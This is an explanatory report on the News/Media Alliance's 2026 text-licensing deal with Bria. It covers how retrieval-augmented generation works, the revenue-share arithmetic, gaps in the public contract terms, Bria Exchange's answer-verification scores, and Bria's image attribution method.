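# The News/Media Alliance's AI licensing deal with Bria

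## What was announced, and what is retrieval-augmented generation?

In March 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association of news and magazine publishers, announced a licensing agreement with Bria, an AI company that had previously focused on images. Each of the Alliance's roughly 2,200 members can choose to license its text to Bria. Bria sells to businesses that run their own AI systems, such as assistants that answer employees' questions, and those systems will draw on the licensed text when they answer. Participating publishers share half of the revenue, with larger shares going to those whose work the systems use more.

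The product uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an AI system fetches documents relevant to a question and uses them to write its answer.

The announcement came no later than March 24, 2026, but the exact day is uncertain. By then Mediagazer, a site that collects media headlines, had listed a story about the deal from the trade publication Digiday, alongside a link to the Alliance. CEPIC, a picture-industry association to which Bria belongs, published a summary, *News/Media Alliance Partners with Bria on AI Licensing Model* (2026), on March 27.

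At that point, the Alliance described the partnership as the foundation for a product still "in development". Each member that wants to take part must sign its own contract with Bria. Bria told members that the partnership meant building "at scale from day one", but neither party said how many of the 2,200 eligible organizations had joined. The contracts are confidential, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from the two parties' statements and from Digiday's *News/Media Alliance signs AI licensing deal to unlock recurring RAG revenue*, which draws on interviews with both.

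### The Alliance and its reasons

The Alliance is mainly a lobbying and advocacy group that represents publishers before Congress, the administration, state governments and the courts. It is also the parent of the American Press Institute, which runs research and programs for local media. Much of the Alliance's recent work on technology companies has been adversarial. It filed a brief in the combined lawsuits that more than a dozen news publishers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Those publishers object to AI systems training on their articles and using them in real-time answers, according to Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits against OpenAI*. In October 2026 the Alliance sent Meta a letter demanding that it withdraw new terms of use, and publicized the letter in *News Publishers Deliver Letter to Meta Demanding It Withdraw New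 Harmful Terms* (2026).

The Bria agreement is part of the other half of that strategy, which is to offer AI companies a way to pay. Danielle Coffey, the Alliance's president and chief executive, called it "a reasonable, responsible alternative" to uncompensated use.

Coffey's main practical argument is that a template reduces transaction costs, the time and legal fees needed to reach a contract. If 2,000 publishers each negotiated separately with 20 AI companies, there would be 40,000 negotiations, and a small newspaper's legal fees could easily exceed its income from the license. With a template, each AI company negotiates once with the Alliance, which Coffey described to Digiday as "the bridge," and each publisher only has to decide whether to sign.

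The benefit should be largest for small publishers, because large ones can already get meetings with AI companies. Roush (2026), in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Meta will pay News Corp, the Journal's owner, up to $50 million a year for at least three years. A county weekly has no prospect of such a contract. Matt Prohaska, a consultant, told Digiday that anything that pools publishers and so gets more attention from technology companies "is a win". Prohaska has a stake in this view, having helped build nine such collectives, but the reasoning seems sound as far as it goes. A template makes it cheaper to sign a contract, but it doesn't ensure that Bria's customers will want a given paper's articles.

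### Bria before the deal

Bria is a small Israeli company. It was founded in Tel Aviv in 2020 and has 82 employees, according to the business profile *Bria AI*, last updated in November 2026. It became known for models that generate images. In 2023 it released a set of models trained on pictures licensed from Getty Images, Alamy, Envato and other suppliers, while several better-known AI companies faced lawsuits over their training data. Getty had bought a minority stake in Bria the year before. Digiday's *Startup debuts new AI models trained on Getty Images and other content* puts the price at $2 million, a figure from Getty's accounts for the third quarter of 2022.

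The news agreement carries over two practices from Bria's image business. Bria already gave picture owners half the revenue from its image tools, and it is offering news publishers the same share. It had also built software to estimate which pictures influenced a generated image, and it used those estimates to decide whom to pay.

Bria planned its move into text at least a year ahead. Intel Capital's *Bria Secures $40M in Series B to Drive Fair Gen AI Usage* (2025), published that March, put Bria's total funding at $65 million and listed music, video and text as the next uses for its attribution software. The agreement with the Alliance is still Bria's first venture into news and editorial content. Bria says it has been distributing revenue to picture owners for more than two years, which is relevant experience and more than most startups in this market could offer. But Bria gave no figures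 when it announced the news agreement, and a system that works for pictures may need substantial rebuilding before it works for articles.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Suppose a regulator issues a new rule on how quickly banks must report cyberattacks. A compliance officer at a bank asks the bank's AI assistant what the rule requires and when it takes effect. The language model inside the assistant finished training eight months earlier, so it contains nothing about the rule. On its own, the model might respond that it has no information about the rule, or it might produce a plausible answer based on older rules.

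A RAG system deals with this by looking things up. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each article in a collection into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A second, smaller model then converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages about similar things have similar embeddings, even if they share few words, as with "Lenders face a tighter deadline for disclosing hacks" and "banks must report breaches sooner". The document store keeps each passage with its embedding and a label that gives the publisher, headline and date.

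When the officer's question arrives, the same small model converts it into an embedding too. The search software then compares the question, *q*, with each passage, *p*. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. A score near 1 means the question and the passage are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they have little to do with each other. Many systems also run an ordinary keyword search, which is better at catching exact names and rule numbers. The software ranks the passages and keeps the best few, in this example five: two from a national business daily, two from a legal trade magazine, and one from a regional paper that interviewed a local bank about the rule.

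The software then copies those five passages, with their labels, into the language model's input, along with the officer's question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model writes its answer with a citation for each statement, so the officer can see that the effective date came from the business daily and the list of exemptions from the legal magazine. This process does not change the model itself. If a colleague asks a different question, the process runs again and may fetch five other passages.

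The example resembles the uses Bria has in mind. Vered Horesh, its chief AI strategy officer, described to Digiday a financial assistant that cites licensed articles when it summarizes market conditions, and a legal chatbot that brings up news coverage of regulatory developments as corroboration. In *From the content AI takes* (2026), an overview for Alliance members, Bria promises that the licensed content is "never exposed to end users directly", so the bank's employee would see the answer and its citations but not the articles themselves.

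Retrieval makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The search may miss a later article reporting that the regulator has postponed the rule. The model may misread a passage, cite one passage for a fact it took from another, or answer from its training and cite a passage that happens to agree. These errors matter to publishers as well as to the officer. If the software fetched five passages, the answer cited three, and one of those supplied nearly everything of value, "use" could mean being fetched, being cited, or supplying value, and each definition would produce a different payment.

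### Retrieval and training

Training sets a model's internal numbers, usually called weights, before anyone uses it. The developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of a word across an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. An article on bank regulation contributes to many of these adjustments, mixed in with those from everything else in the training data. The model may get better at writing about banks as a result, and it can sometimes reproduce passages from a text it encountered often. But it does not store the article as a file, and there is no reliable way to look the article up afterwards or to tell which later answers it influenced.

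A RAG system keeps each article as a separate item in a data store. The operator can add a story the day it is published, correct it later, or delete it if the publisher withdraws, and the next answer will reflect the change. Removing an article from a trained model is far harder, and the only sure method is to retrain the model without it.

Training and retrieval happen at different times, and people in the licensing business use the timing as shorthand to distinguish them. Retrieval happens at inference time, when a finished model is answering a query. A RAG system still needs a trained model, so a license for retrieval does not settle any dispute about what that model was trained on.

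RAG systems can search any collection, including the open web, a company's internal files or a licensed archive. Digiday describes RAG as a process in which AI models "mine the web" for information to answer queries in products like ChatGPT, which is accurate for many consumer products. Bria's product instead searches a licensed archive. According to the News/Media Alliance's licensing page, it "uses licensed content to formulate responses to user queries". The difference matters a lot to publishers because a system that searches the web may use their articles without asking, and many have responded by blocking such systems. Bria cites a figure from Press Gazette and Buzzstream that 79% of the world's biggest news websites now block AI bots. The operator of a closed collection chooses what goes into it, so it can get a publisher's agreement first.

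### Why the difference matters for payment

Software can record each retrieval. If the bank's assistant answers 10,000 questions in a month and uses passages from the regional paper in 40 of them, a log can list those 40 uses with their dates and articles. Fees can then be based on use and recur for as long as use continues. Bria makes this its main selling point to Alliance members, promising that "every use is logged" and that pay will reflect what their content does, with no flat fees. Training leaves no comparable record, because a model's weights don't show how often an article it was trained on has contributed to an answer.

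Training and retrieval can each be licensed for a fixed sum or by use. Meta's agreement with News Corp lets Meta retrieve new stories for its users and train on other material, such as archives, for a reported yearly sum. Bria's own picture business pays the owners of training images according to the images' estimated influence on each new image. This makes payment by use possible for training, if one trusts the estimate. Retrieval provides a simpler factual basis for charging by use, because the system has to select particular passages to work at all.

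Charging by use also moves risk onto the publisher. News Corp's yearly fee reportedly does not depend on how many people ask Meta's assistant about the news. A small paper in Bria's program earns nothing in a month when no customer's question leads to its articles, however much the reporting cost. But it could earn more if demand grows, while a publisher with a fixed fee would have to wait until its contract came up for renewal.

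A log shows how much content a system used, but it doesn't set the price. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, argues that a real market for content at inference time is forming, along with the means of payment, but that buyers set the price because publishers lack leverage. Competition from unlicensed supply is part of the problem. The article includes an estimate that data brokers have built a $1 billion business reselling scraped content, with very little of the money reaching the newsrooms that produced it. A bank that can get much the same articles from a broker has less reason to pay Bria well for licensed ones, and a low price would leave little for the publishers, who share half of it.

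## What does a publisher sign, and how is the money split?

The Alliance negotiated the license terms and gives members the forms, but each publisher provides its articles directly to Bria, and Bria pays the publisher directly. Coffey described the arrangement to Digiday as "kind of a triangular relationship".

The News/Media Alliance calls the license collective, meaning that every member gets the same offer. With most collective licenses, a single body makes the arrangements for many rights holders, and often it also collects the fees and pays them out, as music royalty societies do. Here, each member that accepts signs what the Alliance calls a "direct 1:1 contract" with Bria. Separate contracts may also matter under antitrust law, which restricts competitors from setting prices together.

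### From template to signature

A member starts by filling in a non-binding request form. The Alliance then sends a summary of the key terms and an authorization form to sign. Members can ask to read the full agreements but can't negotiate them, because the text "cannot be altered". A publisher outside the Alliance must join before it can sign, so its costs include membership dues.

Fixed terms keep the template cheap, but they disadvantage publishers with unusual circumstances, such as an existing exclusive contract with a legal database, because these publishers must accept the text as written or decline. The license is non-exclusive, so members can make their own agreements with AI companies whether or not they sign.

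The confidentiality rule bars members from sharing the contracts with any third party. This wording is standard for the program, and the News/Media Alliance used it for an earlier license with ProRata, another AI company, so it isn't evidence that Bria in particular has something to hide. When Digiday asked for specific terms, Coffey declined to give them but called them "very fair".

### What the license covers

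Publishers license their text, but not photographs or video, for use in Bria's retrieval-based AI system. The News/Media Alliance refers to publishers' "owned content", which presumably excludes wire stories and syndicated columns that a newspaper prints but does not own. A small daily that relies heavily on wire copy would have less to license than the size of its website suggests.

Bria may sublicense the system to its customers as a white-label product, which they can present under their own brand. The bank in the earlier example could put its own name on its assistant, and its employees might never hear of Bria. Bria has separate contracts with the publisher and the bank. If the bank misused an article, the publisher would probably have to rely on Bria to enforce the rules, unless the template gives publishers a direct right against customers.

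The Alliance describes a license for retrieval and does not mention training. But according to Bria's *Text Partnerships*, the company's attribution software also works for training and for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of material. Horesh told Digiday that Bria's clients include developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. A description that mentions only retrieval protects a publisher less than a clause forbidding training would, and neither party has said publicly whether the template contains such a clause. A publisher can find out by reading the full agreement before signing.

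### How the payment is calculated

Bria divides the publishers' half of revenue according to its attribution technology, which estimates how much each source contributed to an answer. Suppose *R* is the revenue that counts under the contract, and *s* is one publisher's attributed share, the fraction of the credit that Bria's software assigns to it. Then:

payment = 0.5 × *R* × *s*

The first part, 0.5 × *R*, is the publisher pool.

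Neither party has published real figures, so the numbers here are invented. In one year Bria's customers pay $1,000,000, which makes the publisher pool $500,000. The software credits 100,000 uses of articles from all publishers together, and 200 of those uses belong to one regional paper. The paper's attributed share is 0.2%, and it receives $1,000. (Bria may weight uses instead of simply counting them, but the arithmetic would be the same.)

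The paper controls very little of this. Its payment also depends on how much customers spend and on what other publishers contribute:

| Invented case | Customers pay | Paper's uses | All uses | Attributed share | Paper receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000,000 | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% | $1,000 |
| Prices double, use stays the same | $2,000,000 | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% | $2,000 |
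| New publishers double total use, revenue stays the same | $1,000,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 0.1% | $500 |
| New publishers double both total use and revenue | $2,000,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| New publishers replace half the paper's uses | $1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | $500 |

A falling share is therefore not always bad news. Business customers pay by use, with no subscription, according to Bria's product page *Verification Infrastructure for Enterprise AI*. If every use costs the same amount, say $10, revenue grows in step with use, so the paper earns $5 each time the software credits one of its articles, however much total use grows. New publishers hurt it only if their articles replace its own in customers' answers. That is more likely for a paper that covers national politics much as fifty others do than for the only paper that reports on a particular county's courts.

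New publishers could also lower the payment per use without replacing existing ones, if revenue doesn't keep up with use. For instance, Bria might charge a fixed price per answer while its system draws on more articles for each one, so the same money would be split across more uses.

The formula also doesn't specify whether Bria pools all customers' payments or divides each customer's payments separately. Suppose a law firm pays $900,000 of the $1,000,000, a marketing agency pays the other $100,000, and each accounts for 50,000 uses. If Bria pools the payments, the paper gets $1,000 whichever customer used its 200 articles. If Bria divides them separately, the paper gets $1,800 when all 200 uses were at the law firm and $200 when they were all at the agency. Digiday reports that Bria works out how much of a publisher's content went into "a given AI output" and then splits revenue, which could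 fit either method.

The invented total of $1,000,000 would be small for a program open to 2,200 organizations. If all of them joined and earned equal shares, each would receive about $227 a year. For the paper with a 0.2% share to earn $50,000, perhaps enough to pay a junior reporter, Bria's customers would have to spend $50 million, not far below the $65 million that Bria had raised from investors by March 2025. A niche publisher whose work customers consult constantly could earn far more, but most members probably shouldn't budget for more than a modest supplement. Usage-based payments are also volatile because they depend on demand at AI companies, according to Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain*.

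### What the public terms leave open

The largest gap concerns which revenue counts. The Alliance promises "50% of all revenues for use of their content", which could mean that publishers receive half of everything customers pay for the system, as compensation for the use of their content, or half of only the part that customers pay for content.

The two can differ because Bria sells more than articles. Bria Exchange, the product that supplies customers' AI systems with licensed text and citations, also scores how well the evidence supports each answer and keeps logs for auditors. If Bria attributed 40% of the $1,000,000 to that software, the publisher pool would fall from $500,000 to $300,000, and the regional paper's payment from $1,000 to $600. Resellers' commissions could also affect the split, since "revenue" could mean what the final customer pays or what reaches Bria. And while Bria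 is still signing up early customers as what it calls "design partners", some of them may be using the product free or at a discount, which would eliminate or reduce the payment to the publishers whose articles they used.

It is also unclear who shares the pool. Bria advertises a single network of news, financial, legal and scientific content. To answer a question about a new rule, the bank's assistant might draw on a legal database for the text and a newspaper for the industry's reaction. If the 0.2% in the example were the paper's share of news use only, and news made up a quarter of all use, its share of the whole network would be 0.05% and its payment $250. Bria could instead set aside a separate pool for news, but it would then need a rule for how much of each customer's money goes into it. Either approach could be fair, but publishers would need to know which one applies to estimate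 their income.

Publishers would also find it difficult to check their payments. They would need to know how much revenue counted, their own credited uses and everyone else's. Bria promises members reports on which of their stories AI systems cite, how often, and in which industries. Those reports would cover a publisher's own uses, but the other two figures would still come from Bria's records. Licensing contracts often let the licensor hire an accountant to inspect such records, but for a paper owed $1,000, the accountant would probably cost more than any error was worth. It would make more sense for the Alliance to commission a single audit for all participating members. The Alliance has not said whether the template allows individual or joint audits.

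Several other terms are missing from the public descriptions:

- Neither party mentions a guaranteed minimum payment. They also don't say whether Bria holds back small sums until they reach some threshold, which could delay payment for many local papers.
- The length of the contract is unknown, as are the rules for renewal and for changing the 50% rate later.
- The Alliance does not say whether it receives a commission, or whether any commission would come out of Bria's half or the publishers'.
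- Bria advertises "full IP indemnity", a promise to cover customers' costs if someone sues them over intellectual property. If a newspaper uploaded a freelancer's article that it had no right to license, Bria might or might not be able to recover those costs from the newspaper.

When a publisher leaves, Bria can delete the articles from its own document store, but customers may hold other traces of them. Bria's system logs every query along with the sources used, and customers can export the logs. Customers' own systems may also keep the answers, including any wording the model took from an article. A bank might have to keep such records for regulators, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to rewrite old reports each time a newspaper left the program. Keeping an old answer is very different from continuing to search a stored copy of the article, so a good contract would distinguish between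 them and set a deadline for deletion. Neither party has said whether this one does.

### How much control a publisher keeps

Bria makes its most generous promises in an overview for Alliance members, published in Bria's name on a site separate from its main one. It promises that publishers can decide which content to make available, which uses to permit, and which customers or industries get access, and that they can withdraw if the arrangement isn't working. Bria also urges members to join early because "the terms are being set now", but the Alliance tells them that the agreement is final. The Alliance's page is the better guide to the contract because it explains how members sign.

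The statements could all be true if the template contains options. For example, the text might say that Bria will supply a publisher's articles only to customers outside an exclusion list, and each publisher could fill in its own list without changing the agreement. Bria's promise of identical commercial terms for every member also allows for options, since two papers could both receive 50% while one offers its whole archive and the other only its business pages. The invitation to help set the terms is harder to reconcile with a final text, unless Bria means later versions or the norms of the wider market.

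This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and its support varies from promise to promise. Digiday, as well as Bria's overview, reports that publishers can choose what content to license. Both the overview and Bria's main site cover withdrawal. The main site says publishers' terms "can be updated or revoked", but neither document gives a notice period. The power to exclude particular customers or uses has the least support, because only the overview describes it.

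Excluding customers is also the promise that matters most to publishers with direct sales to lose. A trade magazine that sells a bank 500 subscriptions does not want the bank's assistant to supply the same reporting for a few dollars a question. Bria tells publishers they can "carve out any customer you already serve directly", and that software will enforce the exclusion. This should work well enough when the bank buys from Bria, but some of Bria's clients are software companies that build assistants for other businesses. The magazine could exclude the bank by name, but the exclusion would have no effect unless the software company also applied it. The white-label license allows this kind of arrangement, so a cautious publisher would ask how Bria identifies the final user.

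Exclusions also lose publishers money. For example, a publisher that excludes the whole banking industry gives up income from banks that would never have subscribed.

The deal is a revenue share, since publishers receive a percentage of revenue, and the Alliance itself calls it a "revenue share system". Yet Bria's overview contrasts its payments with "revenue-share or engagement-proxy models", on the grounds that Bria tracks what each article contributes to an answer. Bria also lists revenue sharing among the benefits of its text attribution. Read charitably, Bria is objecting to dividing revenue by crude measures such as page views or the size of a publisher's archive. Attribution may well be a better way to divide the revenue, if it works, but it can't increase the total amount to be shared.

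Bria tells members that quality determines their return and that a regional paper earns "on the same basis as a national masthead". The rate may be the same, but a national newspaper publishes far more articles on subjects that banks and law firms ask about, so its income would normally be much larger. Equal terms do mean that a regional paper doesn't get a lower percentage for having fewer lawyers, which would be a real improvement in most markets for content.

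### Who has joined

No publisher appears to have said publicly that it has signed, and neither the Alliance nor Bria has published a count. The Alliance's announcement of the Bria agreement and Digiday's report named no participants. When the Alliance announced its ProRata license, by comparison, it could point to McClatchy, the Atlantic and MIT Technology Review as members that already worked with ProRata. Those partnerships predated the Alliance's license, so the difference reflects the two companies' starting points more than the appeal of Bria's terms. Some publishers may also have signed quietly, particularly if they read the confidentiality rule as covering the fact that they joined.

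A copy of the News/Media Alliance's program page, of uncertain date, lists the ProRata license but omits Bria, a small sign that the offer may have changed. The copy resembles the version that includes Bria more than the page from before the deal. For example, both refer to "these licenses" in the plural. The Alliance might have removed the Bria offer, or the copy might come from shortly before the Alliance added it. The Alliance does not appear to have announced a withdrawal.

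## What does Bria sell, and to whom?

Members' articles would go into Bria Exchange, which a business connects to its existing AI system. The customer keeps its own language model, whether commercial, open-source or running on its own servers. Bria's product page, *AI that can show its work*, devotes more space to the scores and logs than to the articles, which suggests that Bria expects customers to pay for reassurance at least as much as for journalism.

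### One query from start to finish

If the bank in the earlier example became a customer, its engineers would first connect the assistant to Bria through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Bria says this typically takes less than a day. Bria also offers members' content through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, so an AI agent could consult the articles partway through a longer task.

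The compliance officer then asks what the new rule on reporting cyberattacks requires. Before the officer sees any answer, the assistant sends a request to Bria, whose software searches the licensed collection for evidence. Bria returns three scores and a decision to pass the answer, send it to a person for review, or block it. It also returns citations with each source's name, publication date, relevance score and rights status. Bria logs the time, user, AI system, scores, decision and sources. If a regulator later asks why the bank acted as it did, the bank can look up that entry.

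It isn't clear whether Bria's software or the bank's model writes the answer. The News/Media Alliance says Bria uses licensed content to formulate responses, which suggests that Bria's software writes them. But Exchange works with any language model, which suggests that the bank's model writes a draft and Bria checks it. Bria may offer both. This matters to publishers because, if Bria checks a draft, an article might only confirm something the model had already written, and publishers would want that to count as use.

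### The three scores

Bria defines the scores briefly:

- The Verification Score measures an answer's "overall defensibility".
- The Evidence Coverage Ratio is the percentage of an answer's claims that evidence supports.
- The Source Confidence Index measures the authority of the sources.

Only the second definition is precise enough to work through:

Evidence Coverage Ratio = supported claims / all claims

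Suppose the draft answer about the rule makes 10 claims and the retrieved articles support 8 of them, a ratio of 80%. The two unsupported claims are the size of the maximum fine and the name of the official who signed the rule. If the bank passes answers at 85% or above and blocks those below 60%, a specialist reviews this one. A marketing agency with a pass mark of 75% would pass the same answer. Customers choose their own thresholds, so a "pass" means only that the answer met that customer's standard.

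The ratio also depends on how the software divides an answer into claims. If it treated the fine and the signature as a single claim, the ratio would be 8 out of 9, or 89%, and the bank would pass an answer that it would otherwise review. A simple percentage also gives every claim equal weight, although a wrong figure for the fine could matter a great deal to the bank and a wrong name probably wouldn't.

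Bria does not explain on its product page how it calculates the other two scores. If the Verification Score were a plain average of the other two, a Source Confidence Index of 95 would raise this answer's score to 87.5, above the bank's pass mark. Bria may use a more careful formula, but a customer would need to know it before choosing a threshold.

The Source Confidence Index matters to small publishers because "authority" could mean a paper's editorial standards or its fame. If it means fame, a county weekly whose reporter sat through a trial could score lower than a national paper that summarized the verdict in a paragraph, and customers that insist on high scores might rarely use the weekly.

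### Why a supported claim can still be false

The Evidence Coverage Ratio compares an answer with a collection of articles. If a newspaper printed the wrong effective date for the rule, an answer that repeats the date counts as supported even though it is wrong. If five newspapers repeated the error because they relied on the same press release, the claim would look especially well supported. The checking software can also misjudge a passage, for example by accepting "regulators expect the rule to take effect in March" as support for "the rule takes effect in March". An answer can also mislead, even if every claim in it is true, by leaving out an exemption that covers the bank.

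The opposite error is also possible. The maximum fine in the example might be correct but appear only in the regulator's document, which the licensed collection might not include.

This is probably why Bria talks more about answers being "defensible" than about their being true. Defensibility is valuable to a bank because an employee who relied on a reputable newspaper's report, and can produce the record, is in a better position than one who relied on an unsourced chatbot answer, even if both were wrong. But customers shouldn't read a high score as the probability that an answer is correct.

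Bria gives no test results for the scores on its product page, and no outside test seems to have appeared. A useful test would have experts check a large sample of answers, then report how many passed answers contained errors and how many blocked answers were fine. Research on similar tools gives some reason for caution. In the doctoral thesis *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, Song found that VeriScore, a metric for checking claims, works best on claims like those in Wikipedia and is becoming less useful for telling capable models apart. Song therefore built a harder test, based on books about history and politics, that requires a system to piece together scattered evidence. Song's work also points to a need for better ways to assess the credibility of sources, which the Source Confidence Index is supposed to do. News is likely to be harder to check than Wikipedia, since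 many of its claims are new, disputed or known to only one reporter.

Bria also advertises its combination of three scores in one output as "unavailable from comparable solutions". That may be true of the exact combination, but the general idea is not unique to Bria. *Understanding your Verify Responses results*, a help page from the AI vendor CustomGPT, describes a tool that approves, flags or blocks answers and identifies claims it could not verify. CustomGPT advises customers with unverified claims to add more documents to their own knowledge base. Bria's clearer advantage is that it supplies the documents, with the rights already settled.

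### What paying by use means

Bria charges by use and asks for no upfront license fee, so the bank could try Exchange on a few hundred questions and owe very little if it then stopped. This should help a new product find its first customers, but a new customer brings publishers no income until it uses their articles.

Customers who pay by use also have a reason to limit their use. Suppose the bank's assistant handles 10,000 questions a month and Bria charges $1 per question sent to it (an invented price). If the bank sent every question, it would pay $10,000, and the publishers' half would be $5,000. But most of the questions might be about things like expense claims, for which the bank needs no outside evidence. If it sent only the 300 for which a mistake would be expensive, it would pay $300, and all the publishers would share $150.

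Bria doesn't publish its prices or say whether it charges by the article, passage or answer. It is also unclear whether customers pay for answers that Exchange blocks. Publishers could reasonably expect payment, since the software used their articles to decide whether to block the answer, but a customer such as a bank might object to paying for an answer that nobody read.

### Who the customers are

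Horesh told Digiday that Bria's clients include companies' in-house AI teams, developers of copilots (assistants that work inside other software) and platforms that coordinate several AI agents. Some clients use AI in law, finance or health care. Bria and the Alliance declined to name any, saying that many of the clients' systems were still in development and that clients prefer not to disclose their data sources.

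Both reasons are plausible. A bank can show citations to its own staff and still want to hide its suppliers from competitors. But a company with very few paying customers for text could give the same reasons, and outsiders can't tell the difference. Horesh was speaking in March, when the product was still in development, so some of these clients may have been prospects or customers of the image business.

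In a July press release, Bria (2026) listed Getty Images, the advertising groups Publicis and WPP, the consumer goods company P&G and the game developer Epic Games among the organizations using its image technology in production. The list is impressive for a company with 82 employees and shows that Bria can sell to large organizations. But it is weak evidence that Bria can sell text products, because the people who choose image tools for a marketing department rarely choose research tools for a bank's compliance staff.

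Lawyers mostly need statutes and court decisions, and doctors need medical research, so news would often be a supplement for them. In its March overview, Bria told members that news would come first, followed by legal, financial and scientific content. By June 10 it was advertising all four, although the Alliance was the only content partner it named on the page.

### Has the product launched?

Bria Exchange was probably still small, or not yet on general sale, in late 2026. On June 10 Bria still had a page where it invited companies to request early access and looked for design partners. It also urged businesses there to "join enterprise teams using Bria Exchange", so a few may already have been using it.

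Bria's later publicity has been about images. The standard company description at the end of the Alliance's March announcement of the agreement called Bria a visual AI company that was extending its technology into "broader AI output verification". The equivalent description in Bria's July 1 press release covered only "professional visual assets", and the release mentioned neither text nor Exchange. The release was about an award for image generation, so a focus on images was natural, but companies usually reuse these descriptions whatever the news is.

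In early November, the latest story about Bria listed on the Israeli technology site CTech was an October article by Bria's chief technology officer, Michael Feinstein, about AI in advertising production. There seems to have been no news coverage of a launch. Bria hasn't necessarily dropped the product, since software companies often work quietly with early customers. But Bria is asking 2,200 publishers to sign up, so if its text sales were growing rapidly, it would have an obvious reason to publicize them.

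### Do businesses want to pay for news?

Digiday cited a 2025 McKinsey survey as evidence of rising demand. More than half of enterprises in the survey were using AI agents to find information for employees. The survey is now old, and it measured AI use, which is a poor guide to spending on news. For example, when an employee asks an AI agent about parental leave, the answer comes from the employer's own handbook.

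Bria cites a newer study, in which Anthropic drew on 81,000 interviews across 159 countries and found that unreliability was people's biggest concern about AI. This study is more relevant because Exchange is meant to make answers more reliable. But people who worry about errors don't necessarily control a budget for news, and a company worried about errors has cheaper options, such as restricting its assistant to internal documents, adding free government sources, or having someone check the important answers.

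Purchases are better evidence, and the most relevant come from Factiva, a news and business database owned by Dow Jones. Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers* credits companies' internal RAG systems, not ChatGPT, with creating royalties for publishers, and gives Factiva as an example. In January 2026 Dow Jones announced that Factiva had generative AI rights to more than 8,000 sources. This number shows that publishers are willing to sell, but it is little evidence of how much customers spend, because a publisher may sign a license just for the chance of income. Newsroom America's *Dow Jones' Factiva Shows AI Can Be Built on Journalism's Value* (2026) reports praise for Factiva from Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group, but it gives no sales figures either.

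News Corp, which owns Dow Jones, reported that the subsidiary's revenue rose 7% in the quarter ending in June 2026, partly because of higher content licensing revenue. News Corp also has content agreements with OpenAI and Meta, so the increase may include money from AI developers as well as from ordinary businesses. The results show that journalism licensing is growing at one very large publisher, but not how much of the growth comes from companies like the bank.

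Other publishers are also pursuing business customers. *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* (Peterson, 2026) describes three planned news feeds, the first for investment companies. Axios intends to charge an annual fee based on a customer's size and the value of the assets it manages. It expects to sell mainly to firms that already subscribe to its coverage of mergers and investments. In June, Bloomberg Media (2026) announced that group subscribers could read its articles inside a media-monitoring platform run by Cision, which serves communications departments. Axios's feeds are still only planned, and Bloomberg's arrangement is for human readers. But both publishers are offering well-known business news by subscription to customers who already pay for it, while Bria has to persuade companies to pay by use for a mixed collection from a supplier new to news.

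Fear of lawsuits could help Bria. In News Corp's August results, its chief executive, Robert Thomson, warned that clients of companies that take its journalism without permission are "patently in possession of stolen goods". A court might well disagree, but a cautious bank may prefer to avoid the risk by buying licensed articles from Bria, which promises to cover legal costs. Such a bank would care more about having permission than about which newspapers it gets, and if it already subscribes to Factiva, it may feel that it has enough.

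Local papers would do best with customers who need facts nobody else has reported. One possibility is background checks, in which a bank searches for lawsuits, arrests or bankruptcies before it accepts a client. Dow Jones's Risk & Compliance business, which sells information for such checks, increased its revenue by 11% in the same quarter. A county paper's court reports could be valuable to a bank, even if it needed each one only once.

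## How does Bria work out which sources shaped an answer?

A publisher's pay depends on its attributed share, which Bria's software calculates. Bria has explained its method in some detail for images, but only in outline for text. The text system appears to extend the image system, so the image system is the best guide to what publishers can expect.

### Attribution for images

Bria trains its image models on licensed pictures. It also converts each picture into vectors, lists of numbers like the embeddings a RAG system uses for text, and stores the vectors in a separate database. According to Bria's *Attribution Technology*, when a customer generates a picture, the software analyzes its composition, style, objects, texture, background and foreground, then searches the database for training pictures that resemble it. One photograph may match the new picture's layout, and another its colors.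 The software then gives each match a weight. Bria says this adds less than 50 milliseconds to generation time, and that identical pictures always get identical attributions.

Bria received a patent on the basic method in November 2024, two years after applying. *Attributing generated visual content to training examples* (Adato, Achituv and colleagues, 2024) describes software that determines the properties of a generated picture and each training picture, uses them to attribute the new picture to a subgroup of the training pictures, and then updates a record for the subgroup's source. A later application, *Attributing Aspects of Generated Visual Contents to Training Examples* (Sarid, Horesh-Yaniv and colleagues, 2024), covers attributing separate aspects of a picture. Patent offices check whether an invention is new, so a patent is little evidence that the method is accurate.

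Bria pays only for works that score above a relevance threshold, and it caps how many works can share the money for one picture. Suppose a customer generates a picture of a lighthouse in a storm, the threshold is 0.7, and four training pictures score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. These numbers are invented because Bria does not publish its threshold, cap or weights. If Bria pays in proportion to the scores, the first picture earns 36% of the money, the next two earn 32% each, and the fourth earns nothing. For a picture of a business handshake, hundreds of stock photographs might pass the threshold, and those within the cap would each earn very little.

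This rule rewards unusual work, as Bria intends. Bria also promises suppliers that growth in its catalog "doesn't dilute earnings", which is true only if the new works don't resemble the supplier's own. If a second photographer added a picture of a stormy lighthouse, the first photographer's share would shrink.

### The one-way vector

Some customers run Bria's models on their own servers and don't want Bria to see what they make, for example because a picture shows an unreleased product. According to Bria's developer documentation, they can either send Bria the picture or run the attribution model themselves and send the resulting vector instead. *Attribution by image embedding* describes the second option, in which the customer also sends the name of the model that made the picture, and Bria compares the vector with its database.

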